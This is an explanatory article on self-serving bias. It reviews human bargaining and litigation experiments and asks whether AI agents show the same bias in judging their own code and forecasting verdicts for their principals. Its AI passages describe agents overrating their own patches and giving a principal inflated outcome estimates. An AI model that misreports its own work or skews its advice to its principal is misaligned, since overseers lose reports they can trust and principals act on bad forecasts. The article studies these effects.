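# Self-serving bias when AI agents judge their own task success and negotiating position

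## The question and the measures used to answer it

Self-serving bias is a shift in judgment that favours the party making the judgment, or the party it represents. Psychologists have documented it in people since the 1950s. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concluded that bargainers whose sense of fairness leans towards their own side often fail to reach a deal. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make similar judgments. They write code and report whether it works. They also bargain for people and advise them on whether to take an offer. Do these models favour their own side as people do, and do the remedies that work on people also work on them?

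*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a software engineer who asks a coding agent to fix a fault in an authentication service, which checks who is logging in. The agent writes a patch (a change to the code), and another agent running on the same model reviews it. The second agent describes the patch as "a correct and complete fix" and estimates its chance of success at 92%, but the patch fails.

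In a hypothetical dispute, a customer has not paid a small supplier's invoice. The customer complains that the goods came late and offers $40,000 to settle. The supplier's AI agent reads the contract and the emails and advises that the offer is too low, because a court would probably award about $60,000. The supplier rejects the offer.

The model in the first story graded work that the same model had produced, and the agent in the second forecast a verdict for the side it was working for. That is a reason to check their answers more carefully, but the patch might still have been fine, and 40,000 dollars might really be a poor offer.

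### Agents and principals

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a code editor or an email account, and let it choose its own steps. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as working in a loop, in which the model plans, acts, observes what happened, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished the task or needs to ask a person something.

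A principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. The term comes from law. As Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law*, the principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent then owes the principal loyalty and is liable for acts beyond the authority the principal gave. A program can't consent in this sense and doesn't pay damages, so only part of the legal idea applies to AI agents.

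AI developers have nonetheless borrowed the word "principal". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which shapes the training of the company's model Claude, uses "principals" to mean those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. When Claude negotiates for one person against another, the other person is not its principal. Claude should be honest and considerate towards that person but does not represent their interests.

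Agents of this kind are already in use. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) mentions Pine AI, whose product negotiates bills and pursues complaints by phone for its users, and a Google service that calls small businesses to ask about prices. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees and closed the deals without asking anyone for approval. An agent with that much freedom acts on its own estimates. If it overestimates the likely verdict, it will reject offers its principal would have gladly accepted.

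### What counts as self-serving bias

A judgment is self-serving when it shifts in favour of the person or agent making it, or of a party they represent, while the facts stay the same. Because the facts must stay the same, only a comparison can reveal the bias. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) applies the idea to lawsuits, where the bias exists when plaintiffs systematically expect more from a trial than defendants do.

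Suppose that the same model reads the file on the unpaid invoice many times, half of the time as the supplier's agent and half as the customer's. It forecasts an average award of 60,000 dollars when acting for the supplier and 45,000 when acting for the customer. Only the assigned side differs, so it accounts for the 15,000 gap, which researchers can call a role bias. Suppose instead that the model forecasts 60,000 in both roles and the judge awards 40,000. The forecast is badly wrong, but the assigned side made no difference to it, so an error alone doesn't establish self-serving bias. The bias can also be present when a forecast is correct, since the model might predict the exact award when acting for the supplier but 15,000 less when acting for the customer.

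A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a single pair of forecasts is weak evidence, and the gap has to appear on average. Both agents also need to read the same file. If the supplier's agent has seen a warehouse log that the customer's agent has not, its higher forecast may be reasonable. The gap alone doesn't show which role's forecast is skewed, so both forecasts must be compared with a neutral reader's forecast or the judge's actual award.

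To measure bias in judging finished work, the experimenter keeps the work the same and changes who appears to have written it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing where an action appears in a conversation. In one version, a patch appears in the model's own earlier turn, as something it has just written. In the other, the user supplies the identical patch and asks for a rating. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate the action as more correct, or less risky, when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

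General overconfidence is one of several things that can be mistaken for self-serving bias. Babcock and colleagues list it as a separate bias, in which people assign too high a probability to the events they expect. Kaddour and colleagues found that coding agents overestimate their chances of success, but an agent that overrates every patch equally, whoever wrote it, isn't favouring itself. A model can also favour itself while being too pessimistic. For example, it might give a set of patches a 35% chance of working when they are presented as its own and a 25% chance when they are presented as a stranger's, although 40% of them work.

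A model that keeps choosing its own patches over a rival's shows self-preference, but this may not be bias, because its patches may be better. Khullar and colleagues point out that a stronger model may favour its own answers for this harmless reason. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by running the patches to see which ones work, or by keeping a patch the same and changing only its apparent author.

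Self-serving bias concerns the estimate that an agent would give its own principal in private, so deliberate overstatement to the other side doesn't count. Li and Shi describe the sale of a used car in which the seller asks 15,000 dollars and would accept 12,000. Her agent may quote the higher figure to a buyer without misjudging anything. Loyalty to the principal doesn't justify inflating the private estimate, because a principal who has to decide whether to settle needs an accurate forecast.

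Studies of people usually distinguish sincere error from deliberate misreporting by whether people believe what they say. *Self‐serving biases*, a study of employers and employees, defines the bias as a subconscious change in what seems fair or right. *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception* treats it as evidence of sincere error when people keep inflating their claims even though they know someone will check them. It adds that a false report may begin as a way of looking good and later replace the memory.

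It is far from clear what "subconscious" would mean for a language model, but one can compare the agent's messages to the other side with its reports to its principal. Suppose an agent negotiating for a supplier demands 80,000 dollars from a customer. If it tells the supplier to expect 50,000, it is bluffing the customer, and the supplier knows the realistic figure. If it tells the supplier to expect 80,000 too, it has either misjudged the case or misled the supplier, and the messages alone may not show which.

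Advice that an offer is "too low" is also ambiguous. It may mean that a court would award more. This is an outcome estimate, a forecast of a result that the forecaster doesn't control. Researchers can compare such estimates between roles, and can also score them against the eventual verdict. The advice may instead mean that a neutral person would find the offer unfair. This is a fairness judgment, and because it has no correct answer to score against, comparing roles is about the only way to expose a bias in it.

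### Scoring estimates: ten tasks

Suppose a coding agent completes ten tasks and, after each one, estimates the chance that its patch will pass tests it has not seen. Four patches pass and six fail.

| Agent's estimate | Tasks | Passed | Failed | Actual success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 20 points |
| 80% | 3 | 1 | 2 | 33% | 47 points |
| 60% | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0% | 60 points |

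Overconfidence is the average estimate minus the actual success rate, as Kaddour and colleagues also compute it. The ten estimates average 80% and the agent succeeds 40% of the time, so its overconfidence is 40 percentage points.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and the frequency with which things happen. If an agent is well calibrated, then about 80% of the patches that it rates at 80% will pass. The common summary of how far an agent falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, write it as

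$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

To compute it, one sorts the estimates into bins. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width by default, and in this example each row of the table falls into its own bin. For each bin *b*, one takes the absolute difference between the share of successes, acc(*b*), and the average estimate, conf(*b*), and multiplies it by the bin's share of all the estimates, *n_b*/*N*. The sum over the bins here is 0.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 47 + 0.3 × 60, or about 40 points, usually written as an ECE of 0.40. This equals the overconfidence only because the agent errs in the same direction in every row.

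Neither number measures discrimination, the agent's ability to tell its good patches from its bad ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets you would win, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect.

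Four passing and six failing patches make 24 possible pairs. The passing patch has the higher estimate in 18 of them, the failing patch has the higher estimate in one, and the estimates are equal in five. The usual convention counts a tie as half a win, so the AUROC is 20.5 out of 24, or 0.85. The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only outright wins and would give 0.75. The choice of formula is worth checking when agents answer in round numbers, which produce many ties.

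This agent is very overconfident, but it still ranks its patches fairly well. An engineer with time to recheck six patches could choose the six with the agent's lowest estimates and catch five of the six failures.

Subtracting 40 points from every estimate changes the agent's answers to 55%, 40% and 20%. The average estimate falls to 40%, and the overconfidence disappears. The ECE drops from 0.40 to 0.16 but not to zero, because the agent now underrates its best group (55% estimated, 75% actual) and still overrates its worst (20% estimated, 0% actual). These errors cancel in the average but not in the ECE. The AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, which hasn't changed, so it stays at 0.85, and the engineer would recheck the same six patches and miss the same failure.

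Even a perfectly calibrated agent could be no help to her in deciding where to start. If it answered 40% for all ten tasks, its overconfidence and ECE would both be zero, but all 24 pairs would be ties, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

To improve the ranking, the agent has to learn something about particular patches. Suppose it returns to its original estimates, finds the fault in the failing patch it had rated at 95%, and lowers that one estimate to 60%. The average falls by only 3.5 points, so the agent remains about as overconfident as before, but the AUROC rises to 0.96. Kaddour and colleagues distinguish a uniform downward shift from one that lowers the estimates for failures more. The distinction matters for any proposed remedy, because telling agents to be more modest can substantially reduce the ECE on tasks they mostly fail without helping anyone find bugs.

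These scores cannot detect self-serving bias by themselves, because all ten estimates concern the agent's own work. To detect it, one would have to show the same model the same ten patches and present them as someone else's work. If the estimates then averaged 65%, authorship would account for 15 of the 40 points of overconfidence, and the other 25 would be there regardless of who wrote the code. If authorship raised all ten estimates equally, their ranking would not change, but if it mainly raised those for the failing patches, the engineer would lose the one useful thing the estimates gave her, a sensible order in which to check the work.

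## What bargaining experiments found about people

In 1979 the psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis asked people what would be fair pay for ten hours of work if another person had received $25 for seven hours at the same task. Participants who imagined that they had worked the ten hours answered $35.24 on average, while those who imagined that they had worked the seven hours answered $30.29. According to Babcock and colleagues, the $4.95 difference became evidence of a self-serving bias in judgments of fairness, since the two groups differed only in which worker they imagined themselves to be.

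Both answers are defensible. Pay of $25 for seven hours is about $3.57 an hour, and ten hours at that rate would earn $35.71. The people who had worked longer therefore wanted almost exactly the same hourly rate as the other person. The other answer, $30.29, is about halfway between $25, which would make the totals equal, and $35.71, which would make the hourly rates equal. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, mention a pattern that would explain this, in which people who put less into a task tend to favour equal pay, while those who put in more favour pay in proportion to the work. Each side can therefore benefit by appealing to one of two reasonable principles, without having to invent one.

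The wages in that study were imaginary, but Thompson and Loewenstein also describe a 1974 experiment by Van Avermaet that used real money. Participants worked on a questionnaire for 45 or 90 minutes, completed three or six sections, and were told how much another person had done. Each then received $7 in change and an envelope addressed to the other person, with instructions to take a share and send the rest. On average, those who had worked longer and completed more sections kept $4.68, or $1.18 over half. Those who had done less on both measures kept $3.33, only 17 cents under half. When each person had done more by one measure, participants still kept $3.98. But the experimenter had not told anyone to take a fair share, so some may simply have wanted the money.

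A 1982 experiment by Roth and Murnighan showed how this can prevent a deal. Two players had to agree on how to divide 100 lottery tickets, which set each player's chance of winning a prize. If both prizes were $20, the obvious split was fifty tickets each. If one player stood to win $20 and the other only $5, they could also split the tickets 20–80, which would make their expected winnings equal at $4 each. The $20 players argued for fifty-fifty and the $5 players for 20–80, and pairs failed to reach a deal more often when the $5 player knew both prizes.

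### Strikes over a fair wage

Thompson and Loewenstein wanted to know whether differences of this kind make disputes last longer. They paired 42 business students as the union and the management of a small steel company and gave everyone the same five-page description. Before bargaining, each student privately wrote down what they thought a neutral third party would consider a fair wage. The two sides then exchanged written offers without speaking, and each exchange counted as a day. If the offers overlapped, the midpoint became the wage. After two days without a deal, a strike began, which cost both sides more with every day.

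The students playing the union thought a wage of $10.61 was fair, and those playing management thought $10.46. Each extra dollar of wages was worth $4 million to the union and cost management $5 million, so the 15-cent gap was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. A strike of *D* days cost the union $50,000 × *D* + $5,000 × *D*², and management $100,000 × *D* + $15,000 × *D*². The average strike lasted 7.4 days, and a strike of that length cost the union about $640,000 and management about $1.56 million. Management would have saved about half of its loss by conceding the full 15 cents instead.

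Pairs who disagreed more about the fair wage struck for longer. The line that Thompson and Loewenstein fitted to the data was

$$\text{strike days} = 5.4 + 13.6 \times \text{gap in fair wages (dollars)}$$

For a pair with the average gap, the line implies that the gap accounts for about two of the 7.4 days. The other 5.4 days of delay had other causes and would remain even if the two sides agreed about what was fair. The students stated their fair wages before the talks, so a bitter strike could not have produced the gap. But a third factor could still explain why larger gaps went with longer delays, since combative people might both name one-sided wages and refuse to give way.

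In a second experiment, 180 people negotiated salaries for a teachers' union or a board of education. Some also read a page about the past year, with some events that favoured the teachers and others that favoured the board. A separate group of 28 readers had found the page balanced. Even so, people on the teachers' side who read it thought a salary of $25,273 was fair, compared with $25,122 among those who did not, while the board's figure did not change significantly. Pairs given the page were also less likely to settle on the even split of $25,000 (22% against 43%). Thompson and Loewenstein warn that extra information can inflame a dispute, but this goes somewhat beyond their result, because the page had no direct effect on the length of strikes.

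Half of the pairs stated what salary they thought was fair before the talks, and half afterwards. The gap between the two sides averaged $355 before and $170 after, so bargaining seems to bring people's ideas of fairness closer together. Only the earlier judgments predicted how long a strike would last (a correlation of 0.50, against 0.07 for the later ones). Thompson and Loewenstein also gave the participants a surprise memory test. On average, participants recalled 4.2 facts that supported their own side and 3.5 that supported the other. They did not rate the facts on their own side as more important.

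Real school boards and teachers' unions also disagree about what is fair, and they often cite what teachers earn in similar districts. *Choosing the Wrong Pond* (Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein, 1996) combined a survey of negotiators in Pennsylvania with records of their contract talks. Each side listed the districts it considered comparable. Teachers earned more in the districts the unions listed than in those the boards listed, and strikes were more common where this difference was larger. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, little overlap between the lists strongly predicted a strike.

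The study is a useful check on the student experiments because its participants negotiated real contracts, but it is weaker evidence about causes. In a set of lecture slides titled *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, Autor (2006) points out that it was not an experiment, that some omitted factor may explain the pattern, and that the answers may have been strategic. For example, a district with a long history of bad labour relations could easily have both mismatched lists and frequent strikes. A union president who names only well-paid districts may sincerely find them comparable, or may be repeating the argument she plans to use against the board.

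### The motorcycle accident case

Loewenstein, Babcock, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer designed an experiment that avoids several of these problems. They used a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. They randomly assigned one student in each pair to play the plaintiff and the other to play the defendant. Later experiments used much the same basic procedure.

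Both students read the same 27 pages, which included witness testimony, police reports, maps and the two parties' accounts. Each knew that the other had the same material, and that a judge in Texas had read it and decided how much the plaintiff should receive if they failed to settle. The judge's figure was $30,560, but the students did not learn it until the end. According to Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, the researchers asked a new judge instead of using the verdict in the original lawsuit because they didn't want the students to suspect that someone had chosen the case for its unusually high or low award.

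Before bargaining, each student wrote down the settlement they thought a neutral third party would find fair and their best guess of the judge's award. The experiment could therefore measure bias in both fairness judgments and outcome estimates. Students earned a one-dollar bonus if their guess was within $5,000 of the actual award. They also knew that the other side would never see their numbers, so they had nothing to gain from bluffing.

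They then had 30 minutes to settle, in six rounds of five minutes. They could talk freely, and at the end of each round both submitted a sealed bid. If the defendant offered at least as much as the plaintiff asked for, the case settled at the midpoint of the two bids. Otherwise each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and they went on to the next round. If the sixth round also failed, the judge's award took effect, and by then each side had paid $25,000 in fees.

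The students played for real money. The experimenters gave the defendant $10, and every $10,000 in the case was worth $1. If the two sides settled for $40,000 in the first round, the plaintiff would take home $4 and the defendant $6. If they never settled, the defendant would pay the plaintiff the judge's award of $3.06, and each side would lose $2.50 in fees. The defendant would then have $4.44 and the plaintiff 56 cents, which is less than the $1 the plaintiff would have received by settling for $10,000 at the start. Fees would take half of the original $10.

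Loewenstein and colleagues published the first results in 1993. In a review of experiments in law and economics, McAdams (1998) reports that the plaintiffs' forecasts of the award were on average $14,527 higher than the defendants', and their ideas of a fair settlement were $17,709 higher. Since both groups read the same evidence and received their roles at random, the roles must have produced these gaps.

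The result also contradicted a standard theory of why lawsuits go to trial. In 1984, George Priest and Benjamin Klein assumed that each side's forecast contains random errors, so a plaintiff is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. In their theory, a case goes to trial when these errors happen to push the two forecasts far apart. In the accident case, each side's errors mostly favored that side, which widened the gap between the forecasts.

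### When a gap in forecasts rules out a deal

Why should it matter that two people disagree about what a judge will do? Suppose that the plaintiff expects an award of *P* and the defendant expects one of *D*, and that taking the case to the judge would cost them a further *c_P* and *c_D* in fees. The plaintiff expects to come away with *P* − *c_P*, so she should refuse any smaller settlement. This is her reservation value, the worst deal she would accept. The defendant expects to lose *D* + *c_D*, so he should refuse to pay more than that. The settlement zone is the range between these two figures, and it exists only if

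$$P - D < c_P + c_D$$

The two sides can settle only if the gap between their forecasts is smaller than the fees they can still save between them. Landeo traces this condition to a 1982 model by Steven Shavell. Fees already paid don't count, because a settlement can't recover them.

In the accident case, settling in the first round saves each side $25,000 in fees, or $50,000 together. Each failed round reduces the combined savings by $10,000, so in the sixth round a settlement would save no fees.

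The later experiment by Babcock and colleagues, which tested whether listing the weaknesses in one's own case helps, provides some realistic gaps between the two sides' forecasts. In the group that didn't list weaknesses, the plaintiffs' forecasts exceeded the defendants' by $21,783 on average. Across both groups, the average gap was $6,562 among pairs who settled and $41,800 among pairs who didn't. The table applies Shavell's condition to these gaps.

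| Round | Fees both sides can still save | Width of zone, gap of $6,562 | Width of zone, gap of $21,783 | Width of zone, gap of $41,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $43,438 | $28,217 | $8,200 |
| 2 | $40,000 | $33,438 | $18,217 | no zone |
| 3 | $30,000 | $23,438 | $8,217 | no zone |
| 4 | $20,000 | $13,438 | no zone | no zone |
| 5 | $10,000 | $3,438 | no zone | no zone |
| 6 | $0 | no zone | no zone | no zone |

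These widths are calculated, not observed in the experiments. The calculation assumes that both sides care only about money and are risk-neutral, meaning they value an uncertain award at its average, and it treats each side's best guess as that average. It also assumes that neither side changes its forecast during the talks.

In the first round, a plaintiff who expects the judge to award $41,783 would accept anything above $16,783, and a defendant who expects $20,000 would pay up to $45,000, so they have plenty of room to settle. If both hold out for a better price until the fourth round, she will want at least $31,783 and he will pay at most $30,000. Both would then rather wait for the judge, even though their forecasts can't both be right and settling would still save them $20,000 between them. A pair whose forecasts are $41,800 apart can settle only in the first round, when the range of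 amounts both would accept is just $8,200 wide.

Real pairs will not follow this timetable exactly. People who dislike risk will accept worse terms to avoid a trial, which widens the zone. The zone also widens when a plaintiff hears a good argument from the other side and lowers her forecast. The average of $21,783 combines pairs who nearly agreed with pairs who were very far apart.

A more serious difficulty is that varying the legal fees had no significant effect on how often people settled in Loewenstein and colleagues' 1993 experiment. If the condition fully explained settlement, higher fees should produce more settlements, because settling would save more. Linda Stanley and Don Coursey had also found no significant effect in 1990, in a much simpler game where a coloured chip drawn from an urn decided the trial.

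McAdams suggests that fairness may be the reason. In the 1993 data, the gap between the two sides' ideas of a fair settlement predicted impasse slightly better than the gap between their forecasts. People seem to have judged fairness by the merits of the accident, which legal fees don't affect. A plaintiff who would rather lose money than accept an unfair offer has a higher reservation value than *P* − *c_P*, so the zone may close earlier for her than in the table. Few people can have been completely rigid about this. If both sides had refused to move from their own idea of fairness, every pair in which the plaintiff's fair figure was higher would have failed to settle, whatever the fees.

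### Learning one's role before or after reading

The 1993 experiment showed that people with widely different forecasts often fail to settle, but it did not show whether the difference causes the failure. Competitive people, for example, might both exaggerate their chances and bargain badly. Testing for causation requires changing the size of the bias and seeing whether the number of settlements changes too.

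Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer did this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) by changing the order of events. Some students learned their role first, then read the case, wrote down their two numbers and bargained. The others read the case and wrote down their numbers first, and learned their role just before bargaining. Autor explains the hypothesis behind this design, that people can more easily process information in a biased way than revise an unbiased estimate they have already made.

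McAdams reports that 72% of the pairs who learned their roles before reading the case settled, compared with 94% of those who read the case first. McAdams adds that the plaintiffs' and defendants' forecasts and fairness judgments differed only among students who knew their role while reading. According to Landeo, the pairs who learned their roles first also took longer to settle.

This is much better evidence that the bias causes impasse. When bargaining began, everyone in both groups knew their side, had read the same pages and faced the same fees. Chance had decided who learned their role early, so competitive people should have been about equally common in both groups. Autor also notes that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the analysis controlled for differences in people's perceptions, as one would expect if timing worked by changing those perceptions.

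Unlike the other group, the students who learned their role late had already written down a neutral forecast, and people may stick to a number once they have written it down. So the experiment doesn't show whether reading without a side would have been enough by itself, or whether committing to an estimate before learning their role also helped.

Another worry is that the students were acting, since someone told to play a plaintiff may think plaintiffs are supposed to be optimistic. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and answer that the students had real incentives to do well. The bonus for an accurate forecast was only a dollar, but another $10,000 in the settlement was also worth only a dollar. Many of the students who learned their role first would also have had to keep acting while it cost them money.

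One conclusion drawn from the 1995 experiment was that more evidence may drive two sides further apart if each reads it in its own favour. Lawyers and economists usually expect two sides who know more about a case to settle more easily, and Stanley and Coursey's game fitted that expectation. Players could draw sample chips from the urn before bargaining, and those who drew larger samples settled more often.

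A later bargaining experiment, *When Ignorance Is Bliss*, largely reconciles the two results. Shared information brought the two sides' expectations together when it had only one obvious interpretation, but pushed them apart and delayed settlement when people could interpret it in several ways. A handful of chips is hard to interpret in one's own favour, but both sides can find support in 27 pages of testimony about a collision.

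Most of these participants were students, but Spamann (2024) cites evidence that practising lawyers' predictions about their own cases also lean towards the side they represent. That evidence has a weakness, because lawyers can choose their clients. A lawyer who already thinks motorcyclists generally deserve more may end up representing them for that reason, in which case her role did not cause her high forecast.

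Random assignment removes this problem. Stark and Milyavsky randomly assigned 468 law students from twelve American law schools to act as counsel for either the plaintiff or the defendant in a simulated injury case. They wanted to test whether people who dislike ambiguity are more prone to the bias. They took the bias itself as established, writing that earlier research had found overconfidence and self-serving judgments of fairness even in lawyers and law students who represent someone else rather than themselves.

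### The 2019 replication

In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the role-timing experiment in a computer laboratory. As in 1995, people settled less often when they knew their role before studying the case, but the effect was substantially smaller than the original 22 percentage points.

Hippel and Hoeppner also ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares models and shifts belief towards those that better predict the new data. Most of the belief ended up on a null model, in which the timing of the roles makes no difference. This result partly depends on which models the null model was compared with, so it doesn't necessarily mean the replication failed. Suppose the original experiment leads everyone to expect a difference of 22 points and a new one finds 5 (an invented figure). The analysis favours the null model because 5 is much closer to zero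 than to 22, even if the true difference is 5. Hippel and Hoeppner likewise attribute their result to the much smaller effect.

They still call the replication successful. The effect went in the same direction as before, and they found a plausible mechanism for it. People who knew their role while reading gave more weight to the legal arguments on their own side. Once the analysis accounted for this weighting, knowing the role early had no further effect on settlement. This agrees with Babcock and Loewenstein's conclusion from the earlier experiments that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. It fits less well with the memory test in the teachers' salary experiment, where people remembered more facts that favored their own side but didn't consider them more important.

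This part of the evidence is also less secure than the effect of timing itself. Experimenters can randomly assign when people learn their role, but not how much weight they give an argument. In the original procedure, the students also rated the arguments only after they had bargained, so an angry half-hour of bargaining could have made their own side's arguments look better to them.

The replication offers reasonable support for the claim that knowing one's side early can make a settlement less likely, but weaker support for the size of the original effect. Removing the bias would probably raise the settlement rate by much less than the 22 points reported in 1995, and the Bayesian result leaves open the possibility that the difference is close to zero under tightly controlled conditions.

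## Why people judge in their own favour, and what follows for a language model

In the 2019 replication, people who knew their side early gave more weight to its arguments, but that doesn't explain why. They may have wanted both to take the money and to feel fair. They may have needed to believe their case to argue it well. Or reading with a side in mind may be enough to cause the bias, without any motive. The reason matters for a language model, because it is much easier to see how a program could weigh evidence selectively than how it could feel guilty.

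### Reading with a side in mind

People with a side may look mostly for reasons that support it, find plenty, and forget how one-sided their search was. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) measured this search among 473 debaters at four international tournaments. Organisers randomly assigned debaters to argue for or against a motion, and debaters had 15 minutes to prepare without research. By the end, they had thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other.

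Their beliefs about facts had moved too. Before a debate on freedom of movement in the EU, for example, debaters estimated the chance that more than 35% of British respondents in a survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. Across all the motions, the two sides' estimates differed by about 7 percentage points, with each side leaning towards the answer that helped its case. Debaters were also more confident that their side of the motion would win in the other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. The lopsided arguments accounted for 44% of this gap in confidence but only 14% of the gap in factual beliefs, so one-sided search probably explains only part of the bias.

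Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, also doubts that motives are the main cause. Following Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner, he notes that the bias persists after the role ends, when people no longer have a reason to favour their former side. This is more consistent with coherence-based reasoning, in which someone who starts to lean one way reinterprets the rest of the evidence until it all seems to fit.

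Paying people to be accurate has done little to reduce self-serving bias. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment that offered students 100 euros for correctly predicting the ruling in a simulated criminal case, but the offer didn't reduce their bias. Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize for an accurate answer from 5 to 50 euros. The gap in factual beliefs hardly changed (7.5 points against 8.1), and the gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, a drop that could be due to chance. These results count against the idea that people know the right answer but prefer to give a flattering one. They don't rule out motives altogether, because people who have deceived themselves can't win the prize just by reporting what they believe.

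### Taking more and still feeling fair

Konow (2000), in *Fair Shares*, proposed that people want both money and fairness, and that they ease the conflict by changing their minds about what is fair. In his model, a person dividing a sum of money chooses an amount *y* to take and an amount *φ* to regard as fair. Without the parameters for how sensitive each person is, the model says that people maximise

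$$u = v(y) - f(y - \varphi) - c(\varphi - \eta)$$

Here *v* is the value of the money and *η* is the share the person would consider fair if they had no stake. *f* is the discomfort of taking more than one believes is fair, and *c* is the penalty for self-deception. Raising *φ*, the share the person believes is fair, makes it more comfortable to take a large share but requires more self-deception. If both *f* and *c* are moderate, the person comes to believe that somewhat more than *η* is fair and then takes even more.

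Konow tested this by paying pairs of students to prepare fundraising letters. In one version, each student prepared ten letters and the pair earned $10. Konow credited one student with 55 to 75 cents a letter and the other with 25 to 45 cents, and told them the difference was arbitrary. The student with the higher rate then divided the $10, and the 36 students in this role kept $5.92 on average. Other students, paid a fixed fee to divide the money between two strangers, gave the one with the higher rate $5.08.

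The 36 students then divided another $10 between two strangers, one of whom had the same high rate as them. They had nothing to gain, but they still gave that stranger $5.58. Those who had unfairly favoured themselves in the first round had kept $7.32 and now gave $5.91 to the stranger in their old position. One of them explained, "For some reason I believed that I was getting more money for a reason."

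Konow estimates that self-deception accounted for 57% of the unfairness. Calculated from the dollar averages, the share is lower, about 39% (91 cents of the extra $2.32). His figure is the average of each person's percentage and includes only people whose choices fitted the theory. The students may also have repeated their first division to look consistent, since the experimenter knew who they were. Konow finds no clear evidence for or against this.

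People don't always adopt the idea of fairness that benefits them most, though. In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, Gächter and Riedl (2003) had 45 pairs take a general knowledge quiz, which gave the better scorer a claim to 1,660 points and the other a claim to 830. If the budget then shrank to 2,050 points, the two had to bargain over it on equal terms. The lower scorers could easily have argued for an equal split of 1,025 each, but they felt strongly obliged to accept less. On Konow's account, self-deception may be difficult here because a quiz result is hard to reinterpret.

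### Convincing oneself in order to convince others

William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argue that people deceive themselves because speakers who believe their own case have no nervous habits to hide and are therefore more persuasive. *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020) describes experiments that support both parts of this idea. People bet on how well they had done on an intellectual test, and they became more confident when they learned that they could earn money by persuading others. When the experimenters manipulated people's confidence directly, greater confidence made them more persuasive.

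The evidence from the tournaments is weaker. Debaters whose beliefs already suited their assigned side scored slightly higher, but the result was only marginally significant. The gap in factual beliefs was still about 5 points after an hour of debate, even though debaters could by then list more arguments for the other side, and most of it remained the next day. A belief held only to win the debate would no longer have been useful. Schwardmann and colleagues also consider Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that people reason mainly to produce arguments and persuade themselves as a by-product. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two theories.

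The effects at the tournaments were about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies. Yet the debaters were experienced, and tournament judges predicted the bias fairly well. Evidently people can expect a bias in others and still have it themselves.

### Arguing a side with little to gain

Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) tested whether taking a side is enough to change what people believe in *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*. In one of their ten experiments, participants read about Harrison, a finance chief charged with embezzling $1.5 million, and learned whether he was guilty. They were going to defend or prosecute him in a simple game by pressing the space bar to remove the word "GUILTY" or "INNOCENT" from a screen. They also judged which of his past actions, such as returning extra change or stealing a bike, reflected his true self. On average,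 defenders chose 3.7 of his five good deeds and 1.9 of his five bad ones, while prosecutors chose 2.4 good deeds and 3.4 bad ones.

To check whether reading about a prosecutor's job makes people think of crime, Melnikoff and Strohminger taught another group the prosecutor's rules but told them that they would never play. This group still attributed more good deeds than bad to an innocent Harrison, while people who expected to prosecute him did not. Another experiment reversed the usual tactics, so that interrogators had to befriend Harrison to get him jailed and defence lawyers had to frighten him to keep him free. The friendly interrogators still thought worse of him, so people's judgments followed the outcome they were working towards.

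Most of these participants had something to gain, because the five best advocates in each role would receive $10. In a later experiment, practising lawyers imagined that a client had hired them and were offered no bonus for winning, but their judgments of the defendant's character still differed by side. However, the researchers had first asked them to write about what would make the work personally fulfilling, which may have given them another motive.

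Spamann's experiment is a cleaner test. In a required class exercise, 391 law students worked in groups of two lawyers and a judge on an insider-trading case before a mock Supreme Court. They then predicted the winner in an anonymous survey. Most finished the exercise and survey in 40 minutes or less. Half of the students who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of the judges and 20% of those who had represented the defendant. Some students first saw a reminder to answer as "a neutral, sober observer", but the gap between the two sides was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students made their predictions after arguing, so the arguing itself may have produced much of the bias.

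### The argument for transfer

The case for expecting the same bias in a language model has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In people, knowing one's role changes how one weighs ambiguous evidence.
2. A model acting for someone also reads the evidence with its role in view.
3. The model has learned from text that people wrote, and its developers have trained it to serve a user.
4. Its judgments should therefore shift with its role.

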